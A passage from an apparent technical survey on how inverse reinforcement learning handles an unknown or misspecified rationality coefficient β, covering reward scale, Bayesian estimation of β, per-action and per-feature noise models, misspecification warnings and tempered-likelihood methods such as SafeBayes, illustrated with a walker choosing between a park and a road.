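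In the version of this example that Ghosal and colleagues plot, the advantage switches from comparisons to demonstrations at a β of around 1. Each demonstration is a single choice with no later steps, so there is no entropy bonus and the switch does not depend on the questionable weight in their printed formula for soft values.

Two tests also separated the effects of using β to select questions and using it to interpret answers. In the first, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. A default of 1 ignored the hundredfold difference between demonstrations and comparisons, and using the correct values to select questions was particularly important. In the second, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the robot assumed 10 for all of them. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable feedback, but treated them as far more reliable than they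 were. Correcting the β used to interpret answers mattered more in this test.

### Seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each participant saw five reward functions on the coloured grid and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The game ran at six steps per second, and a participant who did not press a key in time kept sliding in the same direction. The comparisons had no time limit.

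For each participant, the researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth, which gave 35 trials. The fitted β gave lower regret than the default of 1 when the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly.

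Seven people are too few to estimate how noisy people generally are. Each person supplied five of the 35 trials, and one person's trials are likely to resemble each other, so the p-values are too small if the tests treated all the trials as independent. The researchers also gave the participants the reward functions to pursue. The study supports the claim that the same default can be wrong for a hard task and adequate for an easy one, but it tested only one.

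### Later tests

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues reported a similar asymmetry for their Bayesian method. They chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal on small grids, and ran the method with every combination of true and assumed β. They repeated this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds.

With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. The effect of a wrong β depended on the amount of data, but overall a slight underestimate was better than an overestimate. The score was the difference between the demonstrator's and the learner's probabilities of taking the optimal action. Because this score measures predicted behaviour, the experiment supports the asymmetry but doesn't show how accurate the inferred rewards were. The demonstrators were again simulated.

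Some methods still perform well when they select questions using an overestimated coefficient. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that chooses which conversations to ask about and which human teacher to ask. In a simulation, the researchers added random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the teachers' coefficients before the method made these choices, and performance remained stable. They changed only the coefficients used for selection, and only upwards, so the result does not contradict Ghosal and colleagues' finding that too high a β is harmful when a robot interprets the answers.

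### When is a wrong coefficient harmless?

These results are compatible with Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and Abate, under which a wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of policies. The theorem assumes unlimited data and allows rewards of any size, whereas in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations the robot had five pieces of feedback and the rewards had a fixed length.

The fixed size of the reward gap can matter more than the shortage of data. Suppose the walker with a 62.2% chance of taking the park takes the road on three evenings out of five. This walker takes the road on most evenings in about 28% of five-evening records. If the only candidates are R_park and R_road, the odds on R_road are 1.6 to 1 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 10. If the observer instead treats every gap from minus infinity to infinity as equally likely, the probability that the walker prefers the road is 69%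 at every β, because changing β only changes the units of the gap.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition under which rescaling the rewards can compensate for a wrong β. If rewards are weighted sums of features and the demonstrator's coefficient is r times the assumed one, the demonstrator's weight vector multiplied by r must stay within the permitted length.

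An upper limit on the length can therefore cause trouble when the observer underestimates β, as the box prior did for the walker. Ghosal and colleagues gave all their candidates the same length, which also ruled out the smaller weights an observer needs after overestimating β. Whether underestimating or overestimating β does more harm depends partly on which sizes of reward the observer has excluded.

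The same paper bounds the demonstrator's apparent loss, in reward plus entropy bonus, from having the wrong coefficient. The bound is proportional to (r − 1)². For the walker with a gap of 1 and an assumed coefficient of 1, the loss is 0.028 if the true coefficient is 0.5 and 0.067 if it is 2.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the choice of β made little practical difference. The study inferred values from language models' actions, before and after the models reasoned about what to do, and used those values to measure the mismatch between the models' beliefs and actions. Repeating the analysis at several values of β changed the numerical scale of the inferred values but not the direction of the result. The mismatch was smaller after reasoning than before it at every setting.

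The size of a reward matters again if a robot combines the inferred reward with something of known size. Suppose a walker's reward for the park is 1 higher than for the road, and the true β is 0.5. An observer with unlimited data who assumes β = 5 would infer a gap of 0.1, which still favours the park. If the city introduces an entrance fee that lowers the park's value by 0.5, the walker would still prefer the park, but a robot using the inferred reward would choose the road.

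*Reward transfer* is the use of a reward inferred in one setting to plan in another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the observer knows the temperature. It describes this assumption as a common convention and lists it as a limitation. Demonstrations from different experts or institutions may contain different amounts of noise, and a wrong temperature may then affect both the inferred reward and performance in the new setting.

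### Small errors in the discount factor and the environment

The observer also has to assume a discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines errors in these assumptions and proves that, in the worst case, a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct policies. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected that a nearly correct discount factor would be enough.

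The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. This applies to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised demonstrators in any environment where actions make a difference.

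The walker's route through the park shows how this can happen. The original rewards were 1 for each of the first two steps and 10 for arriving home. Suppose another reward function gives 181 for the first step, −199 for the second and 10 for arriving home. With γ = 0.9, the park is worth 181 − 179.1 + 8.1 = 10, as before, and the road is still worth 9. An observer who assumes this discount factor cannot use behaviour to tell the two reward functions apart.

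With γ = 0.91, the original rewards make the park worth 10.2 and the road 9.1. The other rewards make the park worth only 8.2, so the road becomes the better route. The large positive and negative rewards balance at only one of the two discount factors. The smaller the error in γ, the larger these rewards have to be.

For the transition probabilities, Skalse and Abate compare a slippery grid with an ordinary one, where an attempt to move right always leads straight right. On the slippery grid, the same attempt leads straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes then has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. On the ordinary grid, the first reward function gives 1 for moving right and the second gives −1.

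A small difference between environments can have the same effect as this large one if the rewards are large enough. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, and the observer's probability for one of them is wrong by 0.01. The rewards of the two outcomes must differ by 200 for the average reward to be 1 under the assumed probabilities and −1 under the true ones.

Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. A walker who takes the park on 50.1% of evenings prefers the park and one who takes it on 49.9% prefers the road, though they behave almost identically. Excluding small rewards does not solve this problem, because weights of 0.71 for the park and 0.70 for the road have nearly unit length and still produce almost the same behaviour as the swapped weights. The paper proves that if the candidates include all reward functions of some fixed length,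 and the observed policy may be slightly wrong, no behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1. In this example the error matters little, because a robot that chose the wrong route would lose only 0.01.

These are all worst-case results. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the set of reward functions may remove the troublesome pairs, as long as the true reward function remains in the set. A prior that favours small rewards would give almost no weight to rewards of 181 and −199, so an observer with that prior might lose little by assuming γ = 0.9 instead of 0.91.

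## Can the coefficient be estimated from behaviour?

An observer can infer only the product of β and the reward gaps from behaviour, so estimating β requires other information about the size of the rewards. Calibration on tasks with known rewards provides this directly. Without such tasks, the observer can use a prior, a cap on β or on the rewards, or outside knowledge about the demonstrators.

### A prior on β as well as on the rewards

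Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat β as a second unknown. In their experiments, each reward has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The prior on β is a gamma distribution that has a mean of 1 and falls off as exp(−β). A sampling algorithm then explores both unknowns together:

1. Draw a reward function and a value of β from their priors.
2. Compute Q* under that reward function and use the softmax to turn it into a policy.
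3. Compute the probability that this policy gives to the recorded actions.
4. Divide this by the same probability for the current pair of reward function and β. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new pair. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
5. Record the pair and start again.

The researchers discarded the first 2,000 rounds, and the pairs recorded after that approximate the joint posterior. Step 4 of the printed algorithm also divides by the prior density, but their derivation shows that this density cancels because the proposals already come from the prior. Dividing as printed would remove the prior on β, leaving no valid posterior to sample from, because very large values of β with tiny gaps would have infinite total weight.

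Suppose a very long record shows that the walker takes the park on 80% of evenings, so β × gap is 1.39. No gap can exceed 1, which means that β must be at least 1.39. The priors determine the rest:

| Prior mean of β | Posterior mean of β | Posterior mean of the gap | Predicted share of park evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 80% |

More evenings would not bring the two rows closer together.

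Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the algorithm in 2011 on randomly generated decision problems and mazes, with simulated softmax demonstrators. They measured how much value each method's policy lost under the true rewards, averaged over 100 problems. Their sampler's policy consistently lost less than the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. This is possible because the learner can plan with the inferred rewards and avoid the demonstrator's mistakes. A game-theoretic method did about as well as the demonstrator, and the methods of Ng and Russell and of Ramachandran and Amir generally did worse.

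Multiplying the inferred rewards by a positive constant would not change these scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the estimates of β were accurate. It also didn't include a version of the sampler with a fixed β, which would have shown how much the joint estimation helped.

A companion paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), requires the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states, and describes this as clearly separating the reward function from β. The constraint rules out doubling every reward, but the observer can still shrink the rewards towards their average and raise β to compensate. If a park is worth 1 and a road 0, β = 1.39 gives an 80% probability of choosing the park. If the park is worth 0.75 and the road 0.25, the rewards still sum to 1, and β = 2.77 gives the same probability.

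The companion paper also covers several demonstrators with different aims. Each has its own β, drawn from a shared gamma distribution that the model infers along with the rewards. In simulations with 20 tasks and values of β between 2 and 8, the model did better than one that assumed a single reward function for all demonstrators. The shared distribution lets the observer learn about one demonstrator from the others, but it does not determine the units of reward.

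### Learning the reward prior too

Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also put a gamma prior with a mean of 1 on β. They give each reward a Gaussian prior and put a further prior on that Gaussian's mean and width, so the prior on the rewards can adjust to the data. They then use a gradient method to search for the most probable combination of rewards and β.

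Choi and Kim's prior on β puts 95% of its probability below 3, although they call their priors vague. For a walker who takes the park on 80% of evenings in a very long record, the most probable combination under their priors is a β of 0.85 and a gap of 1.63. Raising the prior mean of β to 10 changes these to 1.9 and 0.73. The extra layer makes the reward prior more flexible, but the balance between the two priors still determines how the product of 1.39 splits into β and the gap.

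Estimating β can improve the inferred policy, because β also controls how much weight the data get relative to the reward prior. Choi and Kim showed this on 24-by-24 grids where 30% of moves went astray. When the demonstrator was optimal, their estimate of β rose well above 1, and the resulting policy lost less value than one inferred with β fixed at 1.

They also simulated demonstrators who chose at random among all actions within ε of the best. With β fixed at 1, the loss was smallest at a moderate ε, where that β happened to fit the demonstrator's errors, and grew as ε rose or fell from there. The hierarchical method did best at every ε they tried.

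Other demonstrators planned only a few steps ahead. The hierarchical method again did much better than a fixed β, but its policy was no better than the demonstrator's. Choi and Kim explain that these demonstrators act optimally up to their horizon and randomly after it, a pattern that a single level of noise cannot represent.

The last test used 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis. The hierarchical method predicted the drivers' turns and routes best, ahead of the fixed-β version and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The hierarchical method changed the priors on both β and the rewards, so none of these experiments shows how much of the improvement came from estimating β.

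### A limit on losses instead of a coefficient

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf came to regard the softmax as "rather awkward and hard to justify", so their companion paper offers an alternative without β. The observer puts a prior on ε, the most value that the demonstrator's policy loses in any state, and infers a posterior over policies from the recorded behaviour. For each policy and each ε, the observer keeps the reward functions under which the policy loses less than ε in every state.

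Suppose the walker takes the park 80% of the time and the candidates are R_park, R_road and R_same. The walker loses 0.2 an evening under R_park, 0.8 under R_road and nothing under R_same. If the prior on ε is exponential with a mean of 1, and the observer divides the probability equally among the candidates that each ε allows, R_same gets 52%, R_park 33% and R_road 15%. Once the policy is known, more evenings at the same rate would not change these figures, because the loss-based method uses the record only to estimate the policy. With a softmax, the odds on R_park over R_road would keep growing.

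Kim and colleagues replace the prior on ε with a declared limit on each demonstrator's losses. They also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, because a limit on losses is meaningless unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. Their counterexample to softmax-based methods with preset coefficients has one good demonstrator and many bad ones.

In a version with walkers, the park is the better route. One careful walker takes it on 99% of evenings and has a declared loss of at most 0.01. Ten others always take the road and have a declared loss of at most 1, which rules out nothing. A maximum-entropy observer assumes β = 5 for the careful walker and β = 1 for each of the others, and gives all eleven records equal weight. The most likely reward function then puts the road 0.34 ahead of the park. The park would still come out ahead with four careless walkers, but the road does with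 five or more. Kim and colleagues prove that for any preset positive coefficients, enough bad demonstrators will produce an error of any chosen size below 1, however close to optimal the good one is.

The declared limits prevent this. If the road were better by D, the careful walker would lose 0.99 × D, so D can be at most about 0.01.

Estimating a separate β for each walker would not solve the problem. If the park is better, the best fit for the ten careless walkers is β = 0, which gives each of their choices a probability of one half. If the road is better, a high β gives each of those choices a probability close to one, and only the careful walker needs β = 0. The second explanation fits far better. The feasible-set method succeeds because someone has told the observer which walkers are reliable.

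Kim and colleagues also ran simulations on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew one shortcut. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred rewards. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy.

The maximum-entropy method used β = 1 throughout. The grid has 2,000 combinations of square and action, so rewards that sum to 1 have an average of 0.0005. Unless the rewards are concentrated in a few places, β = 1 describes an almost random demonstrator, and a higher value might have worked better.

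In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to rate answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one of five tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the model rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, below chance.

Declared limits may not be available. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. The observer then has to tune a limit for each demonstrator instead of a β.

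### A coefficient for each action

Using a single β means assuming that the demonstrator is equally reliable throughout. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) instead gives each recorded action its own coefficient α between 0 and 1. It writes α as exp(−u²) and gives u a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero keeps most of the coefficients close to 1 and whose long tails allow a few to be close to 0.

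The method first uses its current estimate of the reward function to estimate how reliable each action was. It then re-estimates the reward function, giving less weight to the less reliable actions, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

The cap on α sets the units of reward, because the prior strongly favours values of α near 1. If the demonstrators are more reliable than an α near 1 implies, the inferred rewards are larger.

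The effect on the walker is easier to see with a simpler prior. Suppose the park is worth 5 more than the road, and each choice has α = 1 with probability 90% and α = 0 with probability 10%. The walker would take the road 0.7% of the time when α = 1, and half the time when α = 0, where the choice is random. The probability that a choice was random is therefore 89% if the walker took the road and 5% if the walker went through the park.

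This prior also limits the damage from a single mistake. It keeps the probability of every choice between two routes between 5% and 95%, whatever the rewards, so one evening can shift the odds between two reward functions by at most a factor of 19. An ordinary softmax has no such limit. But the method evaluates each action using the current reward function, so a poor early estimate could cause it to discard the most informative evenings.

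Zheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids where 10% of the trajectories had an α of around 0.1 and the rest around 0.9. To make unreliable trajectories easier to detect, they used one coefficient for each trajectory instead of one for each action. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately than both the version with a fixed coefficient of 1 and a version with a Gaussian prior on u. The simulated noise closely matched the model's assumptions, which favours the method.

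They then used more than 3,000 taxi trips from Shenzhen. In the training data, 10% of the trips were detours or trips without passengers. The method predicted ordinary passenger trips better than the two alternatives, giving the driver's actions an average probability of about 96% on a typical trip. On the four days they examined, it also identified the trips without passengers better. The drivers on those trips were looking for customers, a goal the model did not include, so their choices weren't random. A low coefficient can therefore mean that a person is pursuing a goal missing from the model.

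### A coefficient for each feature

A person may also attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it.

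Merker and colleagues use a softmax over whole trajectories in which each feature has its own coefficient:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ) )

Here φ_i(τ) is the total of feature i along trajectory τ, θ_i is its weight in the reward, and β_i describes how consistently the person attended to that feature. If β_i is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about θ_i.

Giving each feature its own coefficient makes the scale problem worse, because every feature then has its own unknown scale. Suppose a walker's choices imply a product β_i θ_i of 1 for quiet and 0.5 for shade. A single β would mean that the walker cares twice as much about quiet as about shade, but with two coefficients the walker may care equally about both and attend half as much to shade. A wrong coefficient can then change which route looks best.

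The robot therefore has to ask about features the person may have neglected. To find them, it measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation for simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore that feature. If a feature varies as much as it would for someone ignoring it, the person probably neglected it. The robot then says that it is uncertain about that feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it assigns a high coefficient to the features that the person probably attended to in each set of demonstrations and a low one to the rest. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low values by tuning on simulated feedback, so the method does not estimate them from the person's behaviour.

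In simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried a cup across a table. The reward had four features: the cup's angle, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and a person. After ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, the robot could request up to five more. Requests about the features it had identified generally led to a better reward than requests about random ones, though the advantage depended on which features the demonstrations had neglected. When they neglected height, the learned reward was already good before any requests, because paths that did well on the other three features often did well on height too.

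Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. The robot requested demonstrations in three ways: without guidance, after showing its current behaviour, or after naming the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the paths that the learned reward selected, as a fraction of the range of possible rewards.

| Request | Coefficients | Change in reward |
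|---|---|---|
| No guidance | equal | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its behaviour | equal | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | equal | −0.017 |
| Robot names the feature | one per feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature helped only when the robot also used separate coefficients. When the researchers applied the separate coefficients to all three kinds of request, the differences between the requests were no longer significant, so most of the measured gain came from the coefficients. Naming the feature justified using them, because the robot could then assume that the person was attending to that feature. The gain was small, about 2% of the range. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether it could identify a neglected feature in real people's demonstrations.

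### A low estimate as a warning

The methods so far treat a low coefficient as a fact about the demonstrator. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a sign that there may be a fault in the robot's list of reward functions. In the paper's example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list has no feature for the distance to the table, so the push looks unlikely under every reward function on the list.

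Bobu and colleagues keep a joint distribution over reward functions and β, and update it after each input, to avoid the false confidence that a fixed, high β can produce. If none of the reward functions explains the person's behaviour, the probability shifts to low values of β, so the robot learns little about the reward from that behaviour.

Suppose a walker takes the park on dry evenings and the road on wet ones, and six of ten evenings are dry. The observer knows nothing about the weather and considers only R_park and R_road, with equal priors. At a fixed β of 5, the odds on R_park reach about 22,000 to 1. If the observer instead allows β to be either 0.1 or 5, with equal prior probability, almost all the probability moves to 0.1, and the probability of R_park rises only from 50% to 55%.

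The observer could also record the weather and add a reward function that favours the park on dry evenings and the road on wet ones. At β = 5, this candidate gives all ten choices a combined probability of 94%. The estimate of β then moves to 5, which correctly reflects how reliably the walker chose throughout.

Bobu and colleagues applied the method to demonstrations and, in a user study, to people physically correcting a robot arm with seven joints. They note that they tested only motion-planning tasks with a few possible objectives.

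### Can noise and a missing feature be told apart?

An observer who sees a walker's choices at one fork, but has no record of the weather, can't tell whether the walker is careless or responding to rain, because either kind of walker may go through the park on 60% of evenings. Either a low β or missing features can account for the same choices, as in McFadden's derivation of the softmax.

Repeating a choice under the same conditions can help distinguish random errors from a systematic cause. Suppose the observer could have the walker choose twice each evening. A careless walker with a 60% chance of taking the park would choose the same route both times on 52% of evenings. The walker who responds to rain would do so every evening. If the errors were independent, the chance of the two choices matching on all ten evenings would be about 1 in 690. But a habit would also make the two choices match,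 so repetition can reveal a systematic cause without identifying it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Bobu and colleagues warn that a person may want something outside the robot's list while the robot can still explain their behaviour fairly well using the list. The mismatch then looks like slight noise. A longer list makes this more likely. If the observer allowed a separate preference for each day of the week, some combination would fit any single week of the rain-driven choices perfectly. The explanation would fail only when it rained on different days in later weeks. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the robot needs much more input from the person, and that researchers need to study how to make that input diverse.

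More data do not help if the missing feature always coincides with one on the list. If the walker goes through the park only because there is a bakery in it, their choices will be consistent and the estimate of β will be high. The observer will conclude that the walker likes parks, and will discover the mistake only if the bakery closes or moves.

Asking the person can settle some of these cases. When Merker and colleagues had the robot name a feature, participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising it in their next demonstrations. When the robot only showed its current behaviour, they often misidentified what it had failed to learn. However, the robot can name only features it already represents, so the person has to supply any that are missing.

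## Is tempering the likelihood the same as assuming less rationality?

An observer who doubts the model of the walker can lower β. Another option is to keep β and give the whole record less weight, by raising the likelihood to a power η before combining it with the prior:

P_η(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^η × P(R)

The result is a tempered posterior, which equals the ordinary posterior at η = 1 and the prior at η = 0. For values in between, each choice counts as a fraction η of an observation. Statisticians usually call η the learning rate, although it does not describe how fast the walker learns.

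Lowering either β or η makes the observer more cautious, but the two express different beliefs. A low β means the walker often errs, whereas a low η means the record contains less evidence than the model implies, however reliable the walker is.

### A noisier walker or a shorter record?

Lowering β changes the choice rates that a reward function predicts. If the park is worth 0.28 more than the road, the walker chooses the park on 80% of evenings at β = 5 and on 67% at β = 2.5. Lowering η with β still at 5 leaves the prediction at 80%.

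Suppose the walker takes the park on 16 evenings out of 20, and the observer considers every gap equally likely.

| | Most probable gap | Approximate standard deviation | Probability that the walker prefers the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 99.8% |
| β = 5, η = 1/4 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 93.8% |
| β = 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 99.8% |

With η = 1/4, the observer draws the same conclusions as from five evenings, four of them in the park. Halving β instead gives the same standard deviation, but it does so by doubling every reward gap. This stretches the whole posterior, so the observer is as sure as before that the walker prefers the park.

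The formulas show where the two operations part. For a single choice, replacing β by ηβ gives

exp(ηβ Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(ηβ Q*(s, b))

while tempering gives

exp(ηβ Q*(s, a)) / [ Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)) ]^η

The numerators are identical, so the operations coincide for an observer who omits the normalising sum, as Ramachandran and Amir's printed formula does. They also coincide if the sum is the same for every candidate and cancels. With only R_park and R_road as candidates and seven park evenings out of ten, β = 5 with η = 0.2 gives odds of 55 to 1, exactly as β = 1 does. Adding R_same, under which the walker has no preference, breaks the match:

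| | R_park | R_same | R_road |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 0.03% | 99.97% | under 0.01% |
| β = 5, η = 0.2 | 16.4% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| β = 1 | 68.1% | 30.6% | 1.2% |

Raising the likelihoods to the same positive power keeps them in the same order, so with equal priors, tempering never changes which candidate is most probable. Lowering β can change which candidate is most probable, as it does here.

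Tempering is the same as assuming more noise when an observer estimates the mean of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/4 then has the same effect as doubling the standard deviation, because the normalising factor does not depend on the mean and so cancels. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that when the variance σ² is also unknown, the power η and 1/σ² are interchangeable in the exponent but not in the factor in front of it. The softmax is like this second case, because its normalising sum depends on the rewards the observer is trying to infer.

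An observer can also turn tempering back into a lower β by accident, by rescaling the tempered choice probabilities to sum to one. For example, raising choice probabilities of 80% and 20% to the power 1/4 gives 0.946 and 0.669. Rescaling these gives 58.6% and 41.4%, exactly the softmax probabilities at a quarter of the original β.

### Why do statisticians temper?

One reason to temper the likelihood is that it can overcount repeated choices. For the walker who chose a route once and then repeated it out of habit for fifty evenings, treating each evening as a separate choice gives odds of e^50 to 1 between R_park and R_road. Setting η = 1/50 reduces the odds to 2.7 to 1, which is correct for a single choice at β = 1. Cutting β to 1/50 would give the same odds, but it would describe a walker who takes the better route only 50.5% of the time. A single η works less well for a record that mixes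 habits with fresh decisions, because it discounts both equally.

Statisticians more often temper because they suspect the model is wrong. Thomas and Corander (2019) describe the aim in *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers* as avoiding overconfident convergence to a poor model. Tempering does not change the model itself. Zafar and Nicholls (2024) explain in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* that the parameters keep their meaning, and that tempering changes only how quickly the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting parameter values.

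This is enough if the posterior has the right centre and the wrong width. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, give the example of a normal distribution whose standard deviation is σ in the model and σ* in reality, for which the ideal exponent is (σ/σ*)². In the earlier case, where the observer assumed a standard deviation of 1 and the true value was 3, setting η to 1/9 would raise the coverage of the 95% intervals from 49% to 95%.

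The same correction works for the walker who passes the street market. When the true β was 0.5 and the observer assumed 5, the intervals for the park's value covered the truth 70% of the time, and an η of about 0.28 would restore 95% coverage. When the true β was 5 and the observer assumed 0.5, the intervals were too wide. Correcting intervals that are too wide takes an η above 1, and in this case the right value is about 3.5.

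### A regression that gets worse with more data

Grünwald and van Ommen found a more serious failure in their experiments than intervals of the wrong width. They simulated a linear regression, in which the model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables plus random noise. Only four of the 50 available variables affected the outcome. The observer did not know this and averaged over models that used different numbers of variables.

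The model assumed the same amount of noise in every observation, but the real noise varied. About half of the observations, chosen by coin toss, were "easy", with every variable and the outcome exactly zero. The noise in the rest had twice the variance that the best-fitting model would assign. That model still had the correct weights, so a good answer was available to ordinary Bayesian inference.

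Ordinary Bayesian inference did not find that answer at realistic sample sizes. As data accumulated, the posterior moved to models with more and more irrelevant variables. Its predictions were poor, and it overstated their accuracy. It recovered only with very large samples, and more slowly when there were 100 variables to choose from. When the noise was even, it did very well with either number of variables.

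The problem comes from averaging the models' predictions. When complex models agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, their average prediction is narrow at zero and broad everywhere else. The average therefore resembles the uneven noise, which no single model in the set can represent. It assigns the data a higher probability than the best single model does, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. As a result, models that are poor individually keep their weight.

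They designed the example to cause the problem and say that its importance for real data needs further study. Using a single β similarly assumes that the walker is equally reliable at every fork. This similarity is a reason to test for the same failure in reward inference, but it doesn't show that the failure occurs there.

### How does SafeBayes choose η?

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, picks η by predicting each observation from the ones before it:

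1. List some values of η. Their experiments used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For one of these values, compute the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. For each candidate, take minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next observation. Average these losses over the tempered posterior.
4. Repeat for every observation in the record and add up the averages.
5. Do the same for every η, and keep the one with the smallest total.

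Step 3 takes the logarithm of each probability before averaging. A conventional Bayesian method would average the probabilities first, but when Grünwald and van Ommen tried this, it chose values of η close to 1, which did not improve the predictions.

Suppose R_park and R_road are equally probable, β is 5 and the walker takes the park. The average probability of this choice is 50%, which gives a log loss of 0.69. The separate losses are 0.007 under R_park and 5.007 under R_road, which average 2.51. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that spreads its weight over candidates with conflicting predictions, even if their average predicts well. In the regression example, a smaller η keeps the posterior closer to the simple models with high prior probability, each of which predicts fairly well on its own.

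SafeBayes consistently chose values below 1 in the experiments with uneven noise and predicted far better than ordinary Bayesian inference. It needed about twice as many observations as it did with even noise, which is to be expected when half of them contain almost no information. With a correct model, it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference.

SafeBayes selects a value of η far below 1 only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, so it is unlikely to detect a posterior that settles quickly on a wrong reward function. It is also slow. Testing 25 values of η on a record of 10,000 choices would require computing 250,000 posteriors, and in inverse reinforcement learning each one involves planning under many candidate reward functions. Zafar and Nicholls consider SafeBayes infeasible for models that take hours to fit and have hundreds or thousands of observations.

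### Do the selection rules work?

Wu and Martin compared four rules for choosing η in simulations. One was SafeBayes. Holmes and Walker's rule matches the information gained from the data to the gain expected if the model were correct. The rule by Lyddon and colleagues matches the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which re-estimates the parameters on reweighted data. Syring and Martin's rule draws new datasets from the observed one and adjusts η until the 95% intervals computed from them contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

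In linear regression, all four rules worked well when the noise was slightly uneven, but only the calibration rule kept the nominal coverage when it was very uneven. The errors in the estimates were about the same under every rule, which fits with η controlling the width of the posterior and hardly affecting its centre.

The test most relevant to the walker used logistic regression, which has the same form as a softmax over two options. Wu and Martin wanted to estimate the threshold of improvement at which a patient is equally likely to call a treatment effective or ineffective. The walker's equivalent would be the entrance fee at which he is equally likely to choose the park or the road. The true relationship did not follow the logistic curve. With a mild mismatch, coverage was reasonable but fell as the samples grew. With a larger mismatch, all four rules did badly.

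Wu and Martin then dropped the logistic model and replaced its log-likelihood with a score that counts how many patients each possible threshold misclassifies. With this score, the calibration rule reached 95% coverage, solving a problem that no choice of η had solved under the logistic model.

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) explain in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* that an observer cannot give η a prior and infer it together with the other parameters from the same data. This fails for the walker because the record's probability is below 1, so raising that probability to the power η gives the largest value at η = 0, whatever the walker did. Normalising the tempered choice probabilities prevents this, but changing η is then the same as changing β.

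Lee and colleagues therefore hold back part of the data. For each η, they compute a tempered posterior from the rest and score how well it predicts the held-back observations. They then combine this score with a prior on η to get a posterior for η. They can score the held-back observations one at a time or jointly. Scoring them one at a time favours good predictions, and the posterior for η narrows as these observations accumulate. Scoring them jointly favours values of η whose tempered posterior covers the best-fitting parameters, and some uncertainty about η remains however many observations they hold back.

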